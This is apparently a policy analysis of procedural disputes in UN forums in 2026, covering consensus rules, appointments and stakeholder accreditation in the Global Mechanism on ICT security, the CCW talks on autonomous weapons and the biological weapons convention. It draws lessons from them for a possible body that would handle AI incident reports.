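Whether one state could block the appointment depended on how it was classified. If it was a decision of the forum, a single objection was enough. If it was an act of the chair, the forum could overrule her only by consensus, so a single state that supported her could protect the appointment. When a forum cannot vote, anyone allowed to act without its permission therefore has a large advantage.

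The end of the March debate shows how much a chair can do in a forum that works by consensus. López asked whether the forum took note of her intention, heard no objection and declared it so decided. Iran then took the floor to insist on election by consensus. Russia said it understood that she would find candidates through consultation and that states would then approve them by consensus. She neither accepted nor rejected this, as Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* points out, so everyone could leave believing they had kept their position.

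López had an easier time at the AI Dialogue, where she and her Estonian co-chair invited states and stakeholders to apply to co-lead the thematic discussions. Almost 200 people and organisations sent in 366 expressions of interest, according to the United Nations' *Co-chairs' letter* (2026). Less was at stake, because the discussions contributed only to the co-chairs' summary.

### July 2026: an agenda and eight dissenters

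No further organisational session followed. López consulted informally from late April and named the co-facilitators' countries in a letter on 29 June. Australia and Egypt would guide the group on threats, and Malaysia and the Netherlands the group on capacity-building, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. López also circulated an indicative programme of work so that delegations could prepare for a session that still had no agenda.

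When the plenary opened on 20 July, the forum adopted without objection a revised agenda that covered only the 2026 and 2027 sessions. López said this would leave future chairs free to make adjustments. The forum had taken nearly four months to adopt the agenda, and states may have to negotiate the next one in 2028.

López then explained the appointments by saying she had found a broad understanding among "a great majority of delegations". This body had agreed not to decide things by majority, though such support would be an excellent reason in most UN bodies. Her explanation holds only if she had the authority to make the appointments herself.

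Nicaragua responded on behalf of itself, Burkina Faso, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The eight states disassociated themselves from the procedure and said they would not consider it a precedent. Russia went further in its own statement, saying that consultations between April and June had shown there was no consensus on the candidates and that the chair had presented states with a fait accompli, which Russia did not recognise. Venezuela repeated the complaint about developed countries' share of the posts. The European Union, Switzerland, Mexico, Italy, Canada and Japan supported the appointments.

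After the co-facilitators and the eight states kept their places, Russia and Iran turned to what the groups may produce. Russia said it would not regard reports by co-facilitators as legitimate unless states approved them unanimously. Iran opposed even factual summaries, arguing that whoever writes a summary decides how to characterise the discussion. It preferred a draft text that states would gradually turn into agreed recommendations.

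These objections may matter more than the ones about appointments. López could name the co-facilitators without the eight states' agreement, but the plenary needs it to adopt the groups' recommendations. The groups' first meetings, due on 7 to 11 December 2026, are therefore a better test of her decision than the July plenary was.

### Two bodies that could vote

The General Assembly faced a comparable objection when it appointed the Scientific Panel on AI, and dealt with it by a vote in one afternoon. The United States called the Panel and the AI Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay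 voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members recorded no vote.

Under a consensus rule, the American objection would have been enough to keep the Panel from starting work. But Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote, and Mexico regretted that the vote covered all 40 names together. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained on the whole list because it had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated, whom it linked to a Russian state-owned bank.

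The vote also could not make the United States cooperate. The Panel can work without American approval, but a system for reporting AI incidents would depend much more on the United States, because many of the leading developers are based there. 117 votes in favour would not make those developers report incidents.

The cybercrime committee that Russia cited had a rule between these two. Under General Assembly resolution 75/282, adopted in 2021, it was to seek consensus on substantive matters, but if every effort failed, two-thirds of the states present and voting could decide. This changes the bargaining even if nobody calls a vote. A delegation that expects to lose a vote has a reason to accept a partial concession, whereas under pure consensus it can hold out for everything it wants. A narrow majority still can't force a text through. But the rule protects large coalitions, not individual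 powers, so the United States and China could both be outvoted.

### What consensus is worth

The main argument for consensus is that it keeps rival powers in the same forum. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the July plenary that cybersecurity was one of the few parts of her work where states had regularly reached consensus, even when the broader security environment was bad. Their agreements include eleven norms of state behaviour and eight confidence-building measures.

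Consensus texts also carry political weight with governments that dislike how others apply them. During the dispute over the co-facilitators, López, Russia, Iran and the European Union all relied on reports adopted by consensus. They disagreed about what the reports required, but none denied that the reports applied to them. The United States voted against the Scientific Panel, and can point to that vote when anyone cites the panel.

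Working by consensus delays decisions, as it did with the agenda. It also leaves rules vague, which is harder to see but probably does more harm. Algeria's delegate said in March that reaching consensus on the 2025 report that designed the forum had meant "kicking the can down the road" on some matters. The missing rule on co-facilitators is one example. Removing the disputed clause helped states agree on the text, but they had to have the same argument again once the forum was running.

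CircleID's opinion piece *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* goes further, arguing that three decades of consensus documents have not meaningfully changed how states behave in cyberspace. That may be true, but it is a weak argument for voting, because a government that ignores a norm it accepted is unlikely to obey one it opposed. Rupp attributes the poor implementation to a lack of capacity, persistent disagreements and rising geopolitical tension, and a majority vote would remove none of these.

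For AI incidents, consensus seems worth requiring on a few founding questions, such as what governments should tell each other and when, because an answer that the United States or China rejects would leave out many of the most important developers. Consensus is much less suitable for running the system afterwards. If the official who coordinates urgent notifications resigns, the post can't stay empty while states hold a series of town halls to agree on a replacement. States could agree in the founding text who makes such appointments and what happens if a deadline passes without agreement. According to Iran, the states that designed the Global Mechanism dropped a clause of this kind. That may have been the right choice if keeping the clause would have meant having no forum at all.

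## Who may take part, and who can keep others out?

In the Global Mechanism, a single government can block a decision. It can also keep any company, charity or university out of the formal meetings by objecting to its application, and it does not have to give a reason. In 2026, states blocked 50 of 92 applicants this way.

This evidence, too, comes from a comparison, but a forum on AI incidents would depend on outsiders at least as much. In the Hugging Face case, one company discovered the break-in and another had the records needed to explain it.

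### The accreditation rules

UN (2025) published the rules in an annex to document A/80/257, the final report of the working group that preceded the Global Mechanism. Organisations that already have consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which gives them access to many UN meetings, only have to tell the secretariat that they want to take part. Other organisations apply during an annual window and describe their purpose, programmes and activities. The secretariat sends the applications to all states. If no state objects by the deadline, the forum accredits the applicant for the current five-year cycle.

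An objection starts a longer procedure:

1. The objecting state informs the chair. It may also tell her the general basis of its objection, but only if it wants to.
2. The chair passes on what she has received to all states. She then consults informally for up to three months, trying to resolve the concern.
3. She reports to the next plenary, where states may exchange views.
4. She may then propose that the forum accredit some or all of the contested organisations, but only if she finds consensus.

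The last step gives the objecting state a second veto, and any further consultations have no deadline, so an organisation can stay blocked indefinitely. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, point out that a blocked organisation also has no formal appeal. It can presumably apply again the following year, and the same state can object again. The annex encourages states to object "judiciously, bearing in mind the spirit of inclusivity", but nobody can overrule a state that ignores this advice.

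The annex applies the non-objection rule only to organisations without consultative status, but in 2026 requests from both kinds of organisation went through the same silence procedure, so it is unclear whether having that status avoids the problem in practice. Governments also decide who gets consultative status. ISHR, a human-rights organisation that follows the committee that reviews applications, reports that China, Pakistan and India asked more than half of the questions at a recent session, which led the committee to defer applications. The committee also closed 49 applications because the organisations had stopped replying. Two of these organisations had applied almost ten years earlier and had answered questions for more than eight years.

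Accreditation brings fairly modest rights:

| Activity | Accredited organisations | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Attending plenaries and review conferences | Yes | No |
| Speaking there | In a dedicated stakeholder session; also after states, if there is time and the chair agrees | No |
| Taking part in the thematic groups | Yes, though Russia would admit only invited speakers | Disputed |
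| Joining the chair's informal meetings between sessions | Yes | Yes |
| Submitting written contributions | Yes | Yes |
| Negotiating or deciding | No | No |

According to a United Nations transcript, 14 accredited organisations asked to speak in the dedicated session in July, and López gave them four minutes each, a total of 56 minutes in a week of nine meetings. The speakers included ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, the digital-rights group Access Now, and MGIMO, a Moscow university that trains diplomats. InternetLab, a Brazilian think tank, said its statement also reflected consultations with the broader stakeholder community, so other speakers may have conveyed the views of some blocked organisations.

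Hakmeh and Kaspar argue that this is a poor substitute, because comments have less influence once a text has taken shape. They are probably right, but accreditation would solve only part of the problem. An accredited organisation can hear the formal debate and knows which delegations to approach afterwards, but it doesn't negotiate either.

### The 2026 round

Applications opened on 7 April and closed on 30 April. On 1 June, after the deadline for objections had passed, López sent all states the information she had received. She then asked the eight states that had objected about their concerns and invited them to talk to the organisations they had blocked. On 20 July, she told the plenary that the consultations had been constructive, but that the eight states had reaffirmed their objections and she had secured no further accreditations.

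One of the objections came from Estonia, acting for the European Union, so the objectors were not the same eight states that disassociated themselves from the appointment of the co-facilitators.

Hakmeh and Kaspar, who published the main count, report that Russia objected to 43 of the 50 blocked organisations and that a handful of other states made further objections. The 43 include think tanks, universities, security companies and civil society groups from Europe, the Americas, Asia and Oceania. Hakmeh and Kaspar disclose a stake in the matter, since the two organisations they are affiliated with, Global Partners Digital and Oxford Information Labs, are among the 50. Their numbers nevertheless seem sound, because the Dutch delegate gave the same ones in July and Russia did not dispute them when it replied to its critics.

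The number of applicants is less certain. The EU said 70 entities had "applied within the procedure". NAIIS (2026), a Russian information security association that gained accreditation itself, also gives 70 and attributes the figure to the secretariat. Nobody in the plenary explained the difference. The other 22 may be organisations with consultative status, which follow a simpler procedure, but this is a guess.

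The percentages depend heavily on which total is used. With a total of 92 applicants, states blocked 54% and Russia objected to 47%. With a total of 70, those shares rise to 71% and 61%. This may be why Switzerland accused Russia of vetoing "almost half" of the applicants while the United Kingdom said more than half. A speaker for youth organisations said more than 60 organisations were blocked, which doesn't match the other counts.

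### Russia's reasons and Estonia's

Under the annex, stakeholders must contribute in a technical and objective manner and refrain from politicising issues. Russia's delegate told the plenary that none of the organisations Russia had refused met these requirements. The delegate said they either engaged in "unfounded political attribution of computer attacks", meaning they blamed governments without evidence, or spread propaganda to damage countries' reputations. An article in the Russian daily Kommersant, *Всемирный механизм в действии*, likewise describes the criteria as objectivity and impartiality.

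Nicaragua agreed that organisations working against particular states would find it hard to contribute impartially. China said it supported the participation of non-governmental organisations in principle, provided they followed the agreed procedure and met the criteria.

Other governments disputed Russia's description of the organisations. Poland said that a university research centre in Łódź, which studies international law in cyberspace, was clearly not making political attributions, and suspected that Russia's own motives were political. The EU mentioned its Institute for Security Studies, which had published papers and run training for delegations. According to the United Kingdom, Russia had also objected to six organisations that had contributed to the previous working group with full accreditation. Estonia rejected the criterion itself, arguing that criticism of a state is not propaganda,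 and that a state may rebut its critics but should not use accreditation to silence them.

Estonia also had blocked an organisation by objecting, on behalf of the EU, to Positive Technologies, a Russian cybersecurity company. It published its reasons. The company's parent group holds a licence administered by the FSB, Russia's security service, and has been under EU sanctions since 2023. Estonia also said that the FSB is one of the company's clients. Russia said it was disappointed that states had rejected Russian organisations and that it expected an explanation.

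The two cases differ greatly in scale. Russia objected to 43 of the 50 organisations and would hardly object to its own, so at most seven can be Russian. NAIIS and MGIMO both got in, so European governments did not try to exclude Russian organisations as a class. Estonia was more open about its reasons than Russia, which gave one general explanation for all 43.

But neither explanation is based on the criteria for admission. To be accredited, an organisation must be "relevant and competent" to the forum's subject. The ban on politicising applies to how stakeholders behave after they are admitted, and the chair is responsible for enforcing it. The annex doesn't mention sanctions or links to an intelligence service. A state need not give any reason for keeping an organisation out, so any reason it does give doesn't have to match the criteria.

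Japan, South Korea and others wanted objecting states to explain their objections. Kiribati's delegate said that "an objection was meant to open a conversation, not to quietly close a door", and that small island states depend most on the expertise of the excluded organisations. New Zealand made a similar point about its own isolation. Wealthier governments can hire their own experts or consult companies at home.

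Requiring states to give reasons for their objections would probably let in fewer organisations than these governments hope. Estonia published its reasons, and Positive Technologies was still kept out. The eight objecting states discussed their concerns with López, and none withdrew its objection. Giving reasons does make an objection easier to contest, however. Poland could answer Russia's charge of political attribution only after Russia had made it in public.

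In a forum on AI incidents, Russia's criterion could also let states exclude the people best placed to explain what had happened. Someone who traces an attack by AI agents usually has to name the developer, and may have to say that a government was involved. States could exclude that person if this counted as political attribution.

### What would happen if states objected at random?

A rule that allows any of 193 states to block an applicant is strict even if each state rarely uses it. Suppose that every state has a 0.5% chance of objecting to a given applicant, independently of all the others. The applicant gets in only if all 193 refrain:

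0.995¹⁹³ ≈ 0.38

Where one state's objection is enough to block admission, an applicant would have a 38% chance of getting in, even if each state would accept 199 applicants out of 200. The chance would rise to 75% if blocking required two objections, and to 93% if it required three.

This model's prediction for the 2026 round is quite close on the number of applicants blocked but far too high on the number of states objecting. It predicts that states would block 57 of 92 applicants, and they blocked 50. It also predicts that about 71 different states would object to at least one applicant, but only eight did, and one of them objected to 43.

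States choose whom to block for political reasons, many of which they share with their allies, so their objections aren't independent. In the previous working group, Russia objected mostly to Western organisations and Ukraine mostly to those based in or aligned with Russia, according to SC Media's *Major tech groups, nonprofits iced out of UN working group*. Allies can also leave objections to each other, because a government that expects Russia to block an organisation gains nothing by objecting as well.

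This makes it hard to tell what a rule requiring several objectors would have done. If Russia had lodged no objections and everyone else had acted the same way, at least seven organisations would still have been blocked. A two-objector rule would have admitted any of the other 43 that only one state opposed, but the counts given by delegations and by Hakmeh and Kaspar don't show how many there were. Poland said that only one state had objected to the centre in Łódź, so at least that organisation would have been admitted.

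Even this assumes that governments would act as they did before. Under a two-objector rule, Russia would need only one partner for each objection. Seven other states joined it in the statement against the co-facilitators, and several of them also defended the right to object. These states could agree with Russia on a list of objections beforehand, and the rule would then change very little.

A higher threshold would favour large alliances. If blocking took ten objections, Russia and those seven partners could no longer do it alone, but the EU's 27 members could. Russia would have good reason to reject such a rule, which could not be adopted without its consent. Limiting how many objections each state can make would address mass objections more directly. The limit would have to be low, though, because eight allies with five objections each could still block 40 organisations.

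### Do the thematic groups require accreditation?

Delegates also disagreed about whether the blocked organisations may join the two thematic groups in December. Canada, the United Kingdom, Colombia, Chile and others said the organisations may join. The annex requires accreditation for "substantive plenary sessions and review conferences" and describes the thematic groups as informal meetings with "technical experts and other stakeholders". Canada and the United Kingdom added that unaccredited organisations had taken part in informal meetings of the previous working group in May 2024. More than 30 organisations and experts took the same view in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026).

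Russia replied that the annex provides only for experts who brief the groups. Russia wants all states to approve each briefing and wants the speakers to come from accredited organisations. Iran argued that the annex does not distinguish between plenaries and thematic groups. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) calls López's intention to involve non-governmental organisations in the groups "debatable".

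The first reading fits the text better. The text lists the meetings that require accreditation, and the thematic groups are not among them. The paragraph Russia relies on describes how the meetings "could" proceed, with briefings by state-nominated experts, and doesn't require those experts to be accredited.

China had a better argument because it did not depend on the wording. Its delegate warned that if the groups followed different rules from the plenary, states would trust the groups' results less, and the groups would become little more than workshops. A state that considers a group's membership improper can block the group's recommendations in the plenary, so an open group might achieve less even if it hears better evidence.

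López has to resolve this before December. She wrote to states about the pool of experts on 10 September and 16 November, according to UNIDIR. Because governments nominate the experts, a friendly government could nominate someone from a blocked organisation. Hakmeh and Kaspar recommend this, and also suggest that governments include independent experts in their own delegations. Both routes require a government willing to help, which a European think tank can find more easily than a group that has fallen out with its own authorities.

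### How other bodies admit outsiders

The annex states that its rules set no precedent for any other UN process, so they would not automatically apply to a forum on AI incidents. Governments have several other models to choose from.

The AI Dialogue has open registration. ITU (2026), in a circular passing on the Secretary-General's invitation, described it as a platform for member states and all relevant stakeholders. Outsiders could also apply to lead discussions. Governments give up little by allowing this, because only they will agree on the common understandings planned for 2027. Attendance also doesn't guarantee a chance to speak. CADE's lower estimate was 3,000 participants in Geneva, who would have needed 50 hours to speak for one minute each.

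At the OECD, outsiders work through standing bodies. Business and trade unions each have an advisory committee, and a separate council represents civil society on digital policy. These bodies choose their own members and representatives, so a government that dislikes one charity can't easily remove it from a meeting. They also stay involved from one project to the next, and the OECD consulted them on its incident definitions. But organisations outside these bodies have less access, and the member governments still make the decisions.

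The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, goes further and gives votes to people from outside government. Each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the ILO's annual conference, and each delegate votes separately. The government nominates the employers' and workers' delegates, but the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations must agree. If someone challenges a nomination, it takes two-thirds of the votes cast to turn the delegate away, whereas in the Global Mechanism one objection is enough.

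Governments have half the votes, but a new labour convention needs a two-thirds majority, so if everyone votes, governments can't adopt one without at least a third of the other delegates. Copying this for AI would be difficult. Most countries have employers' associations and trade unions that can claim to represent many people, but the companies that build the most advanced AI models are concentrated in a few countries, and people harmed by AI systems have no comparable organisation to nominate a delegate.

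The commission attached to AI for Good, the ITU's programme of AI summits, is much more selective. It has seats for company executives but none for civil society. If it worked on incidents, it would include people who can order a company to release its records, but nobody who speaks for the victims. Joy Buolamwini said in Geneva that incident reports already tend to overlook victims. They might still be able to submit their own reports, but they would have no say in what the commission did with those reports.

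## Why do the same procedural disputes keep returning?

Diplomats in several UN forums have argued for years about who may attend, who may speak and what a single state can block. A forum on AI incidents would probably have the same arguments. The histories below come from talks on cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and biological weapons. None of these talks handles AI incident reports, so the evidence is again by analogy.

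### The working group on information security

The Global Mechanism replaced a temporary UN working group, open to all states, that ran from 2021 to 2025 and had followed other temporary groups. According to Kommersant, Russia initiated both formats that preceded the Global Mechanism, a group of governmental experts (dating from 2004) and an open working group (dating from 2019).

The group's members disagreed over how to admit outside organisations. They held their first substantive session in December 2021 without a rule and agreed on one only in April 2022. Governments that wanted companies and charities to attend accepted a non-objection rule, which Russia and Ukraine then used mainly to block organisations from each other's side.

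In July 2025 states discussed the draft plan for a permanent successor. A meeting record published by Digital Watch lists Nicaragua as speaking for a group of nine that included Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela. The final plan kept the rule that lets states block applicants, and in 2026 they used it to block 50 of 92.

### Autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Since 2014 they have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike.

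The dispute is over Chapter 10 of the rules of procedure, which covers observers such as the European Union, the Red Cross and campaign groups. The parties have to confirm the rules again at each meeting, so any of them can object each time.

At the review conference of December 2021 the main fight was still over weapons. Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits, and Switzerland regretted that some countries had misused the consensus rule, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Observers became the main procedural issue later:

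| Meeting | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Russia objected to observers taking part; for the first time, delegates held the whole meeting informally |
| November 2024 | Russia set conditions for observers and other states refused them; the meeting again went ahead informally |
| November 2025 | Delegates cut a three-day meeting to one day and finished in 31 minutes, without a general debate |
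| September 2026 | A preparatory committee confirmed the rules after Russia stated conditions that applied to that meeting only |
| November 2026 | Russia objected to observers again, and the review conference could not adopt its agenda on the first day |

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* describes the 2023 meeting, and Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, recounts a more detailed argument the following year. Russia wanted each observer to speak only once, informally, after states had finished every substantive item. Austria replied that delegations could already raise a point of order against a speaker who strayed into politics. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the power to reinterpret the rules so heavily, since this came close to amending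 them. After several hours of closed-door talks, the chair reported no agreement. The dispute had taken up most of the first day of the three-day meeting.

By 2025, finding a chair for the next review conference had become hard, though Switzerland eventually agreed to do it. Varella (2025), in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, finds the difficulty unsurprising after several meetings were taken up by procedural disputes.

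When the review conference opened on 16 November 2026, the expert group on autonomous weapons was finishing a three-year mandate, and delegates had to decide what would follow. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules. But Russia objected to observers, which kept delegates in closed, informal talks for much of the week, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

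States reached a compromise before dawn on Saturday, 21 November. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that they agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has 189 parties but no binding way to check whether they comply. States negotiated a protocol to add one until 2001, when the United States withdrew from the talks. In a joint statement, Russia and China maintain that consensus was close at the time (cooptv, *Erklärung Chinas und der Russischen Föderation zur Stärkung des Übereinkommens*, 2021, in German).

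A review conference in late 2022 created a working group on strengthening the convention, covering subjects that included verification, confidence-building and scientific advice, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The dispute over rules concerned how much one state's dissent should count. News.ru (2022) reported that Russia had proposed a scientific advisory committee with equal geographical representation earlier that year. Under the proposal, the committee's conclusions would have to take account of a dissenting view even if only one state held it.

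Much of the distrust concerns laboratories. Russia accuses the United States and its allies of running secret biological programmes abroad. In the 2021 statement, Russia and China put the number of American laboratories at more than 200. By April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, put it at more than 300, though La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) notes that he gave no documented proof.

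Without a verification procedure, governments also argue about who may investigate such claims. The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of chemical and biological weapons through a separate mechanism. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) that Russia and 17 other states asked him in October 2026 to review the mechanism's rules, and that those rules have not changed in substance since 1990.

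### Is procedure a cover for substance?

Perhaps states argue about procedure to avoid losing an argument about substance. If so, procedural objections should come from states that dislike the likely result, and those states should object most when a decision is close.

Russia's behaviour over autonomous weapons fits both predictions. The Russian Federation (2024) argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that the expert group should only hold discussions. In September 2026, Russia let the preparatory committee confirm the rules when the committee did not have to decide on a mandate for negotiations. Ten weeks later, when such a mandate was up for decision, Russia objected. The day before the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected this.

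But other states disliked binding rules just as much and did not attack the procedure. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to voluntary guidelines, and Germany and Japan also preferred a non-binding agreement. All three had rejected Russia's restrictions on observers in 2024. Opponents of strong rules could also weaken them without a procedural dispute. RBC-Ukraine (2026) describes an earlier session in Geneva where American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing a draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

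The explanation also fits poorly with Russia's demands for binding rules in the Global Mechanism and a binding protocol in the biological weapons talks. Russia may demand these treaties because it expects others to refuse them. But it tries to limit outside organisations both in a forum where it resists new law and in one where it asks for it, so avoiding new law can't be its only reason.

Russia probably timed its November 2026 objection to delay a decision. That motive explains less well why it chose observers as the issue, or why it raised the same complaint at meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war, where nobody was about to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

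### Disputes imported from wars and sanctions

If wars and sanctions drive these disputes, procedural objections should become more frequent after a conflict begins and should target the other side. The same countries should also side with each other in forums on quite different subjects.

The CCW fits the first two predictions well. Russia told the preparatory committee that observers had abused their privileges in 2022 and 2023, the first two years of its full-scale war in Ukraine, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). In November Russia also complained of irresponsible behaviour by the EU, according to Infobae's *Rusia bloqueó una iniciativa de la ONU* (2026). Campaigners quoted in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* suggested that Russia wanted to avoid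 criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Russia also says that it wants to stop observers from accusing it, but the two sides disagree about whether the accusations are fair.

Sanctions had a similar effect on the Global Mechanism, where they were one of Estonia's reasons for blocking the Russian company Positive Technologies. In mid-July 2026, shortly before the first plenary opened, the EU and the United Kingdom imposed new sanctions on nine people and four organisations from Russia over alleged cyberattacks.

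The lists of countries behind joint statements support the third prediction. Of the nine states for which Nicaragua spoke in July 2025, six were among the eight that a year later rejected the way the Global Mechanism's co-facilitators were chosen, and eight of the nine signed the October 2026 request about chemical and biological weapons investigations. Russia, China, Iran, Venezuela and Nicaragua were in all three groups. However, the members of this coalition do not always agree. In November 2026, China and Iran expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol on autonomous weapons, while Russia led the resistance.

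Wars and sanctions seem to have made existing disputes worse and influenced which organisations states chose to exclude, but war cannot explain how the disputes began. The working group on information security already had no rule on stakeholders in December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The talks on a biological weapons protocol stopped in 2001, when the United States left them.

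### Precedents

Governments may fight over a minor rule because they fear that another forum will copy it. If so, they would argue at length over matters with little immediate effect, and would compromise more easily if the text declared that it set no precedent.

Declarations that a decision sets no precedent are common in these disputes. The Global Mechanism's accreditation rules contain one. CCW delegates included one in their 2024 report to cover the switch to informal talks, and they agreed that the very short 2025 meeting would not prejudice the format of later ones. When Russia accepted the CCW rules in September 2026, it said its understanding about observers applied only to that session.

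The fear of setting a precedent is reasonable, because new bodies do adopt rules from earlier ones. The Global Mechanism, for example, inherited its non-objection rule from the working group. But a disclaimer about precedent did not settle the dispute over observers, which suggests that precedent was not the main concern. A Russian working paper of November 2025 proposed confirming the rules for a meeting on explosive remnants of war, again with limits on observers and without setting a precedent. States that think observers should speak freely have little reason to accept such limits even once.

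The disclaimers help delegates finish a meeting, but they also leave nothing settled for the next one. The September understanding about observers, for example, had expired under its own terms by the time the review conference opened in November.

### Vague texts

Vague compromises could also cause repeated disputes, since each side can leave a meeting with its own interpretation and defend it at the next one. If so, the disputes should mostly be about rules with unclear wording.

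Russia makes this argument about Chapter 10, which it calls extremely unspecific. The dispute over whether the Global Mechanism's thematic groups require accreditation is also an example, because the text can be read in more than one way. The latest decision on autonomous weapons may become another. An expert group had already agreed on elements of an instrument without deciding its legal nature, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The review conference also left that question open, so governments will have to return to it by 2028.

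The rules' vague wording doesn't explain why the trouble started when it did. The CCW's parties had adopted the present rules by 2021, and observers had long been allowed to speak under them. The wording was just as vague before Russia began complaining, although the vagueness gave Russia an argument once it wanted one.

Clear rules do not prevent conflict. Everyone in the Global Mechanism understands the non-objection rule, but governments still argue about it because some of them dislike it. In the biological weapons case, the main difficulty is that the convention has no verification procedure, and clarifying the existing text would not create one.

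### The low cost of objecting

Under a consensus rule, a single state can block a decision with a short statement or letter. If the disputes keep returning because objecting takes so little effort, objections should be common where one is enough to block a decision and rarer where one has no effect.

Unlike the CCW, the General Assembly can vote. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026*. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call for negotiations and 5 opposed it. Russia and the United States voted against both times. In the CCW a month later, the states that wanted binding rules had to give way even though they were in the majority.

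Objecting is easy for every state, yet only eight blocked applicants to the Global Mechanism in 2026. That ease explains how a small minority can keep a dispute going, but not which states will do so or what they will object to.

A consensus rule can hide how many states agree with an objection. One diplomat at the conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) said that a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied that "nobody's innocent", suggesting that other countries supported Russia's objection. A government that privately welcomes an objection can let another state make it and take the criticism. Making objections politically riskier might therefore bring more opponents into the open without reducing their number.

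Russia lost little in November. Delegates crowded around its representative late on the last night, diplomats accused its delegation of acting in bad faith, and the consensus text allowed work on autonomous weapons to continue. But the text included no commitment to the binding rules that Russia opposed.

### Did a permanent mandate reduce disputes?

If temporary mandates cause the disputes, arguments should be worst when a group begins or ends, and a permanent body should have fewer. The working group on information security had to agree on its stakeholder rules from scratch. The autonomous weapons conference took place in the year its expert group's mandate ended, and on the last night delegates were still discussing how the next group would work. The new mandate runs for two years and will produce the same problem again.

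The dispute over accreditation returned in the Global Mechanism's first year, even though the forum is permanent. The founding text already contained an accreditation rule, so states did not have to spend months writing one, as their predecessors had in 2021 and 2022. They also avoided another debate about whether the forum should exist. But they argued about how to apply the rule, and 50 organisations were still blocked.

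It also left many decisions temporary, including the agenda, the choice of chair and the yearly round of applications. Disputes about organisations already admitted should become less common, but each new applicant can start another.

The CCW shows the same problem over a longer period. The convention is permanent and its rules of procedure are written down, but each meeting has to confirm the rules. If each meeting had an 80% chance of doing so without trouble, the chance of five in a row doing so would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the rules stayed in force until the parties agreed to change them, a state that withheld its agreement would leave the existing rules in place.

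How long the rules last therefore seems to matter more than how long the forum lasts. For an AI incident body, this favours rules that continue automatically over rules that need approval at each session. But automatic continuation also makes a bad rule harder to remove. If the founding text allowed one state to exclude a company or a research group, that state could protect this power for as long as the body existed. Governments might then negotiate harder at the start, because they would expect to live with the result for decades. The Global Mechanism has completed only one annual round of accreditation, which is too little to tell whether its disputes will fade as members get used to the rules.

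### The case for procedural objections

States that raise procedural objections often defend them as protection for countries with little power. A small state cannot match a large one's army, market or staff of experts, but under consensus its objection counts as much as the large state's. It can insist that the forum follow the agreed procedure rather than let a few allies settle the matter privately. Russia used this equality argument when it proposed giving weight to a lone dissent on scientific questions. At the Global Mechanism's first plenary, China made a related criticism of Western states for discussing the capabilities of the most advanced AI models in a narrow circle.

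Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the Global Digital Compact negotiations, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries suspected "AI safety" could become a way to deny them the technology. A reporting system might raise the same fear if, for example, wealthy governments used incident reports to justify restricting exports. A country that could not delay such a system would have to rely on others to protect its interests.

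Egypt, which is not a party to the CCW, had no such power in November 2026. On the last day of the conference, its delegation shouted at the president in protest at the exclusion of several non-party states from the negotiations, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

The defence is less convincing as an account of who benefited in these cases. Russia is a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the Security Council, and the United States ended the biological weapons protocol talks. Small states were often numerous enough to win a vote. Meyer described the problem as one in which "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority". The 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons in 2025 included Kiribati, Nauru, Lesotho and Sierra Leone. In the 2024 dispute over observers, Niger's delegate said his country was affected by the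 weapons under discussion and had hoped to talk about those instead.

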